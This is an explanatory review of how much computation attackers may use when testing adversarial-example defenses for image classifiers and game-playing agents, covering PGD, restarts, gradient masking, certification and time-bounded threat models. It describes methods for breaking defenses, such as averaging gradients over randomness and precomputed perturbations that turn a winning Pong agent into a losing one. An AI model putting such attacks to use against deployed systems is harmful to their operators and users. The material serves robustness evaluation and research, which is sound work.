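# Attacker computation in adversarial threat models: iterations, restarts and attack ensembles

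## Norm-bounded attacks and what they cost to run

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that recognised a cat now outputs "dog". Researchers have proposed many defenses, and they usually test a defense by attacking it. The attack is a computer search for a harmful change, and it can run for a second or a week. Many defenses have survived a short search and then failed under a longer one. Researchers disagree about what such a failure proves, and in particular about whether a defense should have to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing time.

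### The threat model and the worst-case loss

The designers of a defense state a threat model, which describes the attacker they claim to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this description into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For image classifiers, the goal is usually to cause any wrong label. Most tests assume the attacker has full knowledge, including the network's weights and how the defense works. The capability that threat models nearly always specify is how much the attacker can change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

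Size is measured by a norm, which gives the distance between two images. The most common choice is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. An L2 budget instead limits the Euclidean distance between the two images.

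Once ε is fixed, robustness has an exact definition, the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here x is an image with correct label y, f is the network, D is the distance under the chosen norm, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the image x′ within distance ε of x that has the highest loss, and the expectation E averages that loss over images. Robust accuracy, which is based on errors instead of loss, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

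The formula contains no term for computation. The maximum covers every allowed image, whether or not anyone could find the worst one. Nobody can find it by checking them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and a budget of 8 allows up to 17 whole-number settings for each, so the number of candidates can have nearly 3,800 digits. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst-case loss is computable in principle but usually intractable in practice. Computation becomes a factor when testers approximate that loss instead.

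### How projected gradient descent works

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the natural benchmark among attacks that rely on gradients. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. A typical L∞ attack runs as follows:

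1. Choose a random starting image within the allowed distance of the original.
2. Run the image through the network to get the loss (a forward pass), then work back from the loss to the pixels to get the gradient (a backward pass).
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and move that value by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result: move any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
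5. Repeat from the second item for a set number of steps, then check the network's answer.
6. Restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds on this image if any run succeeds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\right)\right)$$

If one pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2 and a random start at 105, a positive gradient moves the value to 107. A second positive gradient would move it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because the other 3,071 values have also moved, the next step takes it to 106.

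This example shows why a step count means little without a step size. Crossing the whole range from 92 to 108 takes eight steps of 2. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of that size, so a value that began at one end could not reach the other. Twenty steps of 2 are more than enough to cross the range, but twenty steps of 0.5 cover only 10 brightness levels. With very large steps, the search can jump back and forth across the range without settling. Carlini and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the number of steps an attack needs grows with the budget and shrinks as the step size grows.

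### Why the settings change the result

The loss, as a function of the pixels, has many local maxima. A gradient gives the slope at only one point, so PGD moves uphill from wherever it starts. It may stop at a low maximum or run out of steps before reaching one.

How much this matters depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images and found many separate peaks in the loss, far apart but very similar in height. One run is nearly as good as another in that case, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their defended network scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one start. Its accuracy fell modestly, to 89.3%, against 100 steps with 20 restarts, which takes fifty times the computation.

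Other networks are far less stable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks under a small L2 budget, first with 10 steps and then with 200, using five restarts for each step size both times. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its initially correct answers under the 10-step attack and 8.4% under the 200-step attack, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two. Across the 42 networks, the 10-step score was almost uncorrelated with the later drop (rank correlation −0.006).

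The number of steps an attack needs also depends on its algorithm. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new attack, compares several methods on a CIFAR-10 defense at totals of 10 to 1,000 steps. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, levelled off only after 500 steps. It performed poorly at 20 steps or fewer, although it is a strong attack with enough steps.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

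Success and failure carry different weight in these tests. If an attack finds an allowed image that the network misclassifies, the question is closed for that input: the network is not robust there. If the attack finds nothing, either no such image exists or the search missed it. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. The opposite bound comes from a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the network's prediction on a given input:

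certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Carlini and Wagner set out these two routes in 2016 and warned that a weak attack can leave the upper bound useless. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 75.28% for a budget of 8/255. That figure is an upper bound from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, so the model misclassifies at least 24.72% of the test images under attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that most certificates work only on networks designed for the purpose, that checking even a modest ordinary network is often intractable, and that a proof covers only the images tested.

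More attacker computation can only push the upper bound down towards the truth, as long as the tester keeps every success from the earlier runs. It cannot push the figure below the truth, because each success is an actual misclassified image within the budget. (The tester does have to check that last condition, and experienced people get it wrong, as one of the cases below shows.)

### Gradient masking

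A defense can also stop PGD through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove any of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within each defense's own threat model, using 100 to 10,000 steps depending on the defense.

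Gradient masking can arise in several ways. Some defenses include an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong. Others chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes with each computation. If an attack with many steps does no better than an attack with one step, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed, the gradient search is probably stuck because of masking.

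The standard way to attack a randomised defense is to compute the gradient several times at each step, with fresh randomness each time, and follow the average. This works, but it multiplies the gradient computation at each step by the number of gradients averaged. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used this method on a classifier that adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. They plotted the classifier's loss and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once they averaged over the randomness.

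Their results on 100 CIFAR-10 images show the effect of each addition to the attack. AutoAttack left accuracy at 61.8%, and plain PGD with 500 steps left it at 54.0%. They then attacked a copy of the network that used a simple average in place of the unusual rule for combining predictions. The resulting images reduced the original network's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients lowered this to 27.5%, and further steps, up to 100 gradient samples per step and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. Extra computation helped, but the largest single drop came from attacking the modified copy. An earlier version of this evaluation contained a bug that produced changes ten times larger than the budget allowed, and the team had to correct its claims.

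### Counting the cost

Four quantities now determine the price of an attack on one image. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, multiply them:

$$C = K \times N_S \times N_R \times N_E$$

K is the amount of computation in one backward pass through the network, N_S is the number of steps, N_R is the number of runs from random starts, and N_E is the number of gradient samples per step. For a network without randomness, N_E is 1.

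Their own defense passes each image through a randomised encoder and a decoder before classifying it. They compared it with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The default attack on the new defense used one start and 20 steps, with 40 gradient samples per step, for a total of 800 backward passes. Each pass took 5.4 times as much computation as a pass through the comparison networks, mainly because the decoder is large, so the attack was equivalent to 4,320 passes through those networks. The comparison networks faced 100 steps from each of 50 starts, or 5,000 passes. The two attacks therefore used similar amounts of computation, and comparing only their step counts, 20 and 100, would make the test of the new defense look misleadingly easy.

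Bakiskan and colleagues then raised the factors one at a time. Their strongest attack had left the defense at 39.53% accuracy. Using 100 steps lowered this to 38.93%, and using ten restarts lowered it to 39.38%, although ten restarts alone raise the computation to 43,200 units. Changing the attack method had a much larger effect than adding the computation that the formula measures. At the default settings, their best direct attack left accuracy at 61.28%. They reached 39.53% by attacking a version of the defense with a differently trained decoder and then using the resulting images against the original defense.

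The simple formula also leaves out some of the computation. Every step needs a forward pass as well as a backward pass, and *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that attacks of 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Some attacks also run extra searches inside each step to tune their settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every forward and backward pass and holds all attacks to the same maximum, since a limit on steps alone would favour methods that do more work per step. For plain PGD, the simple formula is still a good guide to running time. When Huang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 200, a factor of 20, their measured attack time rose from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), a factor of 19.

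Testing a non-random network with 20 steps from a single start takes 20 backward passes per image, while testing it with 1,000 steps from each of ten starts takes 10,000. The second test therefore takes 500 times as long, so if the first takes a minute over a set of test images, the second takes a little over eight hours. That is a nuisance for a researcher comparing dozens of models, but hardly an obstacle for someone trying to break one.

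*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still used a short test, evaluating small clothing-image classifiers with 20 steps and three restarts and saying that this kept the computation manageable and that the loss had already levelled off. A paper of this kind typically gives ε as a limit on the attacker but mentions the 20 steps only when describing the experiment, so it is unclear whether it claims security only against 20-step attacks. This matters when someone else attacks the same network with the same ε but thousands of steps and the accuracy collapses, as happened to a group of defenses known as logit pairing. The designers can reply that they never claimed security against so long a search, and the attackers can answer that the threat model set no limit on searching.

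## The case for leaving attacker computation unbounded

Many researchers who attack defenses hold that a threat model with no stated limit on search permits any amount of it. Athalye and colleagues said so bluntly in their 2018 advice on writing threat models. Designers may hide some things from the attacker, such as the network's weights, but they should avoid unrealistic constraints. The leading example is a limit on computation: "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". A cap below several thousand steps would be such a restriction. If two networks are otherwise equally robust, but an attacker needs one second to find an adversarial example for one and ten seconds for the other, then in their view the slower search adds no robustness.

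A year later, Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye, wrote that they could think of few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. They told designers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to develop the best attack. This assumption covers both the human work of inventing an attack and the machine time for running it.

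In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same demand of language model defenses, with one qualification. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as with encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Their "unbounded" therefore means roughly that a defense should not count as secure if an attacker could buy enough computation to break it. Under a stricter version, which follows from the definition of robustness, even an attack that required an impossibly long search would count against the defense.

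### One counterexample is enough

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a classifier f as robust at an image x, for a budget ε, if

$$\forall x':\quad D(x,x')\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

The claim is that every image within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. A single exception makes the claim false, whether someone finds it by luck or after 50,000 steps. Anyone can check the exception by measuring its distance from x and running the network once.

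Published claims usually concern a percentage of images. Athalye and colleagues recommend claims such as 90% accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full access to the network. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an attacker refutes that claim if the network misclassifies more than 1,000 of them. The claim specifies the attacker's perturbation budget and access to the network, but not how much computation the attacker may use.

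ε is an artificial limit too, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats. But there is a reason to cap the change to the image and not the search, because ε helps to decide which answers are mistakes. A tiny change should not alter what a photograph shows, so if the label changes, the network is wrong. A large change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. Search time does not affect which answer is right, since an altered photograph shows the same cat whether it took a second or a week to find.

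This is a good reply, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose a network has an adversarial example near every image, but no computer could find one in a thousand years. Its robust accuracy is zero by the definition above, yet Nasr and colleagues would be willing to call it secure. Anyone who agrees with them has given up the strict existence argument, at least where the purpose is to stop attackers.

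### Research with no attacker in it

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying robustness: to stop attackers, to learn how badly a system could behave in the worst case, and to measure how close machines have come to human abilities. The last two don't involve an opponent who has to pay for computation.

When an attack is used only to measure reliability, a cap on its computation would make the measurement worse. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. If a powerful search finds no failure, that is strong evidence that random disturbances won't cause one either, and the evidence gets stronger the harder the tester has looked.

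The reliability motive gives a reason to search for a long time, but it doesn't make every adversarial example found that way important. Brau and colleagues note that people rarely meet adversarial perturbations by chance unless the perturbations are large. An engineer who worries only about chance failures may reasonably ignore an image that took a million steps to find.

The comparison with people is cleaner. Networks match or beat humans on many image benchmarks, yet changes that a person would hardly notice can reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the two reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways. The length of the search has no bearing on that difference. (They do mention that people who get only a brief look at an image seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples, but that is a limit on the viewer's time, not the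 attacker's.)

### What a cap on steps rules out

Carlini and colleagues also object that a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach, which a cap on steps does. When a defense includes an operation with no usable derivative, an attacker can approximate the derivative, but Athalye and colleagues found that this often takes more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Attacks that use no gradients often need more than 100,000 queries to the network. Carlini and colleagues cite one case in which even ordinary gradient descent needed a million steps. A cap of 1,000 steps would exclude all of these attacks but allow one that does a hundred times as much work in each step.

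Proponents of unbounded attacker computation do accept one similar-looking limit, on how many queries an attacker can make to a network whose weights are secret. The operator of an online service can enforce that limit by refusing to answer, but nobody can enforce a limit on an attacker who runs a copy of the network on their own computer.

The objection about method is weaker against a cap on total computation, measured in operations or money, because attackers could divide the total among attacks however they liked. Supporters of the unbounded view object to these caps on more practical grounds, arguing that designers are poor judges of how much computation an attack needs. In two cases, designers estimated the computation for one attack when another needed less. One defense that Athalye and colleagues studied resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers dismissed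 an attack over a larger range of random patterns as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues sampled from the patterns, averaged the gradients and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Another defense, PixelDefend, shifts each image towards more typical ones before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and ruled out a direct attack partly because of the computation it required. An attack using an approximate gradient avoided that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

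### Stated limits and test settings

Carlini and colleagues, who hold the unbounded view, also insist that anyone attacking a defense must keep to the threat model its designers stated. If the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, showing that tiny L∞ changes fool the network is useful but doesn't break the defense, because they never claimed to resist such changes. It would be inconsistent to apply this rule to norms but not to computation, so whether a long attack counts as a break depends on what the designers wrote.

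Designers can include a computation limit in their threat model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort as one of an attacker's capabilities, along with knowledge and perturbation budget. Suppose a team claims 60% accuracy at 8/255 against any attacker who computes at most 10,000 gradients per image. An attack that lowers accuracy to 10% by computing a million gradients doesn't refute this claim, though customers would want to know about it. To refute it, an attacker has to get accuracy below 60% with 10,000 gradients or fewer. The attacker can use any method within that limit, so a clever short attack can succeed where the team's own 10,000-step test failed.

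A claim can survive in this way and still be of little use. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) examined a defense that cleans each image with a second neural network. Its designers claimed security only against attackers who do not know about the cleaning. Athalye and Carlini thought this claim worthless, since any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present. They attacked with full knowledge of the defense, using unmodified PGD and a budget of 4/255, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, to 0%. This showed that the claim was too weak to be worth much, although it did not refute the claim under the rule that both of them signed a year later. On the unbounded view, designers may likewise state limits on attacker computation, but others may ignore most of the resulting claims.

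Most designers state no limit on the attacker's computation, as in the example claim of 90% accuracy. An attacker may then use any number of steps, and breaks the defense by finding images within the perturbation budget that push accuracy below the claimed figure. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial examples are often easy to find outside the threat model, but only those inside it disprove the original security claim.

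Some designers state no limit on computation but test with only 20 steps. On the unbounded view, the 20-step test is evidence for their robustness claim and doesn't restrict the claim to attacks of that length. If 5,000 steps lower accuracy from 60% to 10%, the claim of 60% robust accuracy is false, even though the network did score 60% in the shorter test. Carlini and colleagues want later papers to quote the lower figure and treat the original result as wrong. By this reasoning, the long attack on logit pairing was a fair break if the designers had set no limit on computation. A longer attack doesn't refute a team that reports only "accuracy against 20 steps of PGD", but that report isn't a claim of robustness.

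This seems the right way to divide the cases. Designers can state a limit in one sentence, and readers can then decide whether they care about an attacker that weak. Without that sentence, readers would have to guess which experimental settings the designers meant as part of their claim.

### What searching cannot settle

Nobody can run an unlimited attack. Checking that further steps make no difference shows only that one method has stopped improving. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines an ideal curve for each network, which gives the share of images that stay correctly classified as the budget grows, and judges attacks by how well they estimate it. For an ordinary network, nobody knows this curve. Attacks can therefore easily refute a claim of robustness against unlimited computation, but they cannot confirm it. Carlini and colleagues accept this, and say that designers should try as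 hard as they can to break their own work before believing in it.

A complete verifier is a program that either proves a network robust at an image or produces a counterexample. Brau and colleagues explain that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so no known method stays fast on every such network as the networks grow. It can therefore seem unfair to hold defenses to a standard that nobody can compute efficiently in general.

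Certified robustness addresses both difficulties by not requiring an exact answer. Any image it certifies as safe must be safe, but it may fail to certify some safe images.

### How a certificate works

The simplest kind depends on how fast a network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Suppose the network gives each class a score, and "cat" leads the next class by a margin M. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L × d. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, and even then it shrinks by at most √2 × L × d. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

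$$C(x)=\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a Lipschitz constant L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, the certified radius is 0.24. An attacker cannot find an adversarial example within that radius with any amount of computation, because none exists. Calculating the radius takes a single forward pass if the designers built the network to have a known L.

A large margin does not prove that a network is robust unless there is a known bound on its Lipschitz constant, L. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

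Another technique, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each unit in the network could take. If a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe. The ranges tend to be too wide, because the method assumes every value can reach its worst extreme at the same time.

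Randomized smoothing works on almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes a majority vote on the label and derives a safe radius from the size of the majority. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence requires more copies, so the defender needs extra computation for every prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and speeds up certification nearly tenfold.

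### What a certificate costs

The main drawback is lower accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other with training that also keeps the interval ranges narrow. For larger images, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with L = 1 and up to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy in the table counts images that the network classifies correctly and has a proof for.

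| Network | Images and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues, certified training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
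| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, L2 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

Of the two networks from Melis and colleagues, the one with certified training has a true robust accuracy between 35.84% and 36.69%, so even an attacker with unlimited computation could lower it by at most 0.85 percentage points beyond what AutoAttack achieved. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images safe within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 41.99%. Certified training narrowed this range but lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points on unaltered images and by about 5 points under AutoAttack.

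The higher figure from Hu and colleagues, 81.7%, covers a much smaller budget. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 36/255 moves each brightness value by less than one level out of 255. Moving every value by 8 levels, as the L∞ budget allows, gives an L2 distance about twelve times as large. When they tripled the L2 budget to 108/255, the same network's certified accuracy fell to 55.8%. On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy is severe even without an attack. For comparison, the ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 classified 78.0% of images correctly.

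Transformers, the design behind most language models and many image models, are especially hard to certify because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. *Position* (2025), a paper on certification as a security method, concludes that certification is still far from widespread deployment. A certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can receive a valid certificate for "dog".

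The software can also be wrong, and the theorem protects against unlimited computation only if the program calculates what the theorem requires. Brau and colleagues describe a widely known certification program so flawed that it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than such a score allows. A common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

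At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from a specialised network called SortNet. Brau and colleagues report that one of the strongest uncertified networks, trained on 300 million computer-generated images, keeps 74% accuracy under attack. Someone choosing between them has to weigh a proven accuracy of 40% against a 74% measured only with the attacks tried so far. On the unbounded view, the 74% stays provisional however many attacks have failed.

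## The case for bounding attacker computation

For many purposes, it is enough for a defender that no realistic attacker can find an adversarial example, even if some exist. Encryption offers only this weaker kind of protection. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) points out that no method of encrypting long messages can withstand an attacker with unlimited computation. Some researchers hope for similar protection in classifiers. They see computation as a capability of the attacker, like knowledge of the weights, and think a threat model should limit it.

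### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues drew the comparison with encryption in 2017. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (a "polynomially bounded" adversary). Mądry and colleagues thought that researchers did not yet understand the complexity of machine-learning problems well enough to set such a limit, so they limited the attacker's information instead. Their "first-order adversary" can use the gradient of the loss but not, for instance, its curvature, which describes how the gradient changes. They conjectured that no attack of this type would find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. This class of attacks is broad, because researchers solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods.

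Their main evidence was the experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, on five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. They attacked both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, running each attack until the loss levelled off. The final losses on each network fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained network. The loss also dipped along the line between any two end points, so the runs had reached different local maxima.

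This makes it unlikely that PGD often misses a much higher peak on these images. If one start in 10,000 led to such a peak, the chance of missing it in 100,000 runs would be about 0.005%. The runs would probably have missed a peak that only one start in ten million leads to.

Attack runs that reach similar losses can still produce different labels. An attack succeeds once the loss is high enough to change the network's answer, so if that threshold falls within the narrow band of losses, some runs succeed and others fail. On the defended MNIST network, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy against a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%.

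The first-order limit does not cap the number of steps. An attacker who computes a million gradients is still a first-order adversary, and Mądry and colleagues let their own runs continue as long as the loss kept rising. Designers who test with 20 steps therefore can't cite this work to justify excluding an attack with 1,000.

Limiting the attacker's information also rewards gradient masking. An attacker who had to rely on the true gradient would learn nothing from a defense that rounds each pixel value. Whether an attack that uses an approximate gradient still counts as first-order is a matter of definition, but attackers can use one either way.

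### Adding time to the perturbation budget

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put a price on time directly. They consider it impractical to assume that realistic attackers have unlimited computation, because an attack that takes days is of little use against a system that works in real time. Some attacks also do far more work per step than others. A few compute how every input value affects every class score, which takes work proportional to the number of values times the number of classes. The usual perturbation budget ignores all of this, so Sheatsley and colleagues replaced it with

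$$B(p,\theta,x)=\ell_p(x)+\theta\,T(x)$$

Here ℓ_p(x) is the size of the distortion under the chosen norm, T(x) is the time the attacker took to find the altered image x, and θ is the weight given to that time. Setting θ = 0 gives the usual budget, and θ = 2 describes an attacker who cares twice as much about time as about distortion.

Suppose one attack finds a change of size 0.10 in 0.40 units of time, while a quicker attack needs a change of 0.20 but takes only 0.05 units. If time is ignored (θ = 0), the slower attack is better because its change is smaller. With θ = 1, the total is 0.50 for the slower attack and 0.25 for the quicker one, so the quicker attack is better. The totals are equal when θ is about 0.29.

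Neither term can be negative, so an attacker with a total budget b and a positive θ has at most b/θ units of time. But the formula adds a distance to a duration, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Doubling the processor's speed has the same effect as halving θ. Sheatsley and colleagues accept that the right value of θ depends on the attacker, and they tried values from 0 to 2 instead of arguing for one.

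To see how much time matters, they split well-known attacks into components and recombined them. The components were four loss functions, three ways of choosing which input values to change, three norms, four optimisation methods, and two optional features (a random start and a change of variables). That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, only eight of which already existed. They ran each one for 1,000 steps on seven datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of clothing images, and four sets of security data covering phishing sites, network intrusions and malware.

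They then defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack as a standard for comparing the attacks. For each budget, it uses the result of whichever attack leaves the network with the lowest accuracy. On a graph of accuracy against budget, its curve follows the lowest points of all 576 attacks' curves. An attack ranks highly if the area between its curve and the ensemble's is small. None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget.

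Nobody could carry out the Pareto Ensemble Attack in as little time as its formula counts. An attacker has to run several attacks to learn which works best, but the formula includes only the time taken by the best one. If ten attacks take a minute each, the attacker needs ten minutes, but the formula counts one. Sheatsley and colleagues call the ensemble theoretical and use it only for ranking, so the undercount does little harm to their results, but it makes a time-limited attacker look stronger than one could be.

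The effect of including time depended on the norm. Under the L0 norm, which counts how many input values the attacker changes, the MNIST rankings changed greatly when time was included. Under L2, they changed gradually as θ increased. Under L∞, they hardly changed, and the attacks that did best without time included also did best at θ = 2.

This only weakly supports bounding computation in the case that matters most here, because the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is an L∞ budget. It isn't evidence against a bound either, because Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks against each other, and a ranking can stay the same while every attack in it gets stronger with more time. They also found that the best attack varies with the network. In one comparison on MNIST, under L2 with time ignored, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially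 trained one. A designer who wants to claim security against an attacker with one minute would therefore have to try many kinds of one-minute attack.

### Real deadlines

Some attackers have very little time to compute. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Tekgul, Marchal and their colleagues attacked programs that play Atari games by watching the screen, which shows 60 frames a second. In Pong, after allowing for the program's own response time, an attacker has about 0.0163 seconds to alter each frame. A one-step gradient attack took 0.0013 seconds on their hardware, so about twelve steps would fit in that time. A thousand steps would take 1.3 seconds, or nearly 80 frames. One existing attack needed 5.3 seconds of computation during play, so the attacker would have had to freeze the game. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement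 Learning* (2019) likewise describes attacks computed separately for each frame as too slow to run live.

Tekgul and Marchal found a way around the twelve-step limit, which looks justified here because the game sets it rather than the tester. Their attacker copies the program's network, records one game, and spends about 36 seconds searching for a single pattern that misleads the program when added to almost any frame. During play, adding the pattern takes 0.000027 seconds. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the pattern changed the program's average result in Pong from winning 21–0 to losing 21–0.

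The precomputed pattern also defeated Visual Foresight, a defense that had stopped the live one-step attack. Visual Foresight predicts each frame from earlier ones and overrides the program's action if the real and predicted frames lead to very different choices. It restored the program's average winning margin to 21 points against the one-step attack, but the margin was only 0.7 against the precomputed pattern. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have made the defense look completely successful.

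Preparing in advance makes an attack somewhat less effective, because one pattern has to work on frames nobody has seen yet. An earlier attack of this kind fooled a network on 78% of ImageNet photographs, and attacks tailored to each image usually do better. A deadline can therefore weaken an attack without limiting the computation used to prepare it.

The same difficulty appears when one tries to write the limit down. The worst-case loss takes a maximum over every image within distance ε. A bounded version would take it over attack procedures A that cost no more than C:

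$$\max_{A:\,\mathrm{cost}(A)\le C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(A(x,y)),y)\right]\quad\text{where } D(x,A(x,y))\le\varepsilon$$

If C includes only the time that A takes to run, a program that stores an adversarial version of every test image can stay within the limit by looking up the answer almost instantly. Fresh images would defeat the lookup table, but a precomputed pattern can still work on them. The definition of the limit therefore has to specify whether C includes the work of designing and preparing A. A frame rate can limit only the computation done during play.

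Many attackers have no deadline. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) mention spammers who alter an image to get it past a social network's filter. A spammer can spend a week searching for an alteration that works before uploading the image.

### Time limits in competitions

Kurakin and colleagues also describe a contest in which every program had the same time limit. Google Brain organised it for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, and some teams submitted attacks while others submitted defenses. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images and scored nothing for images it hadn't finished.

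The organisers set this five-second limit to control how much computation the contest needed. They received 156 attacks and 107 defenses, and ran every defense on the output of every attack for 5,000 images. If every program had used its full allowance, the final round would have kept their 100 virtual machines busy for about seven weeks. The limit was therefore reasonable for a contest, but it was not an estimate of how long a spammer would wait.

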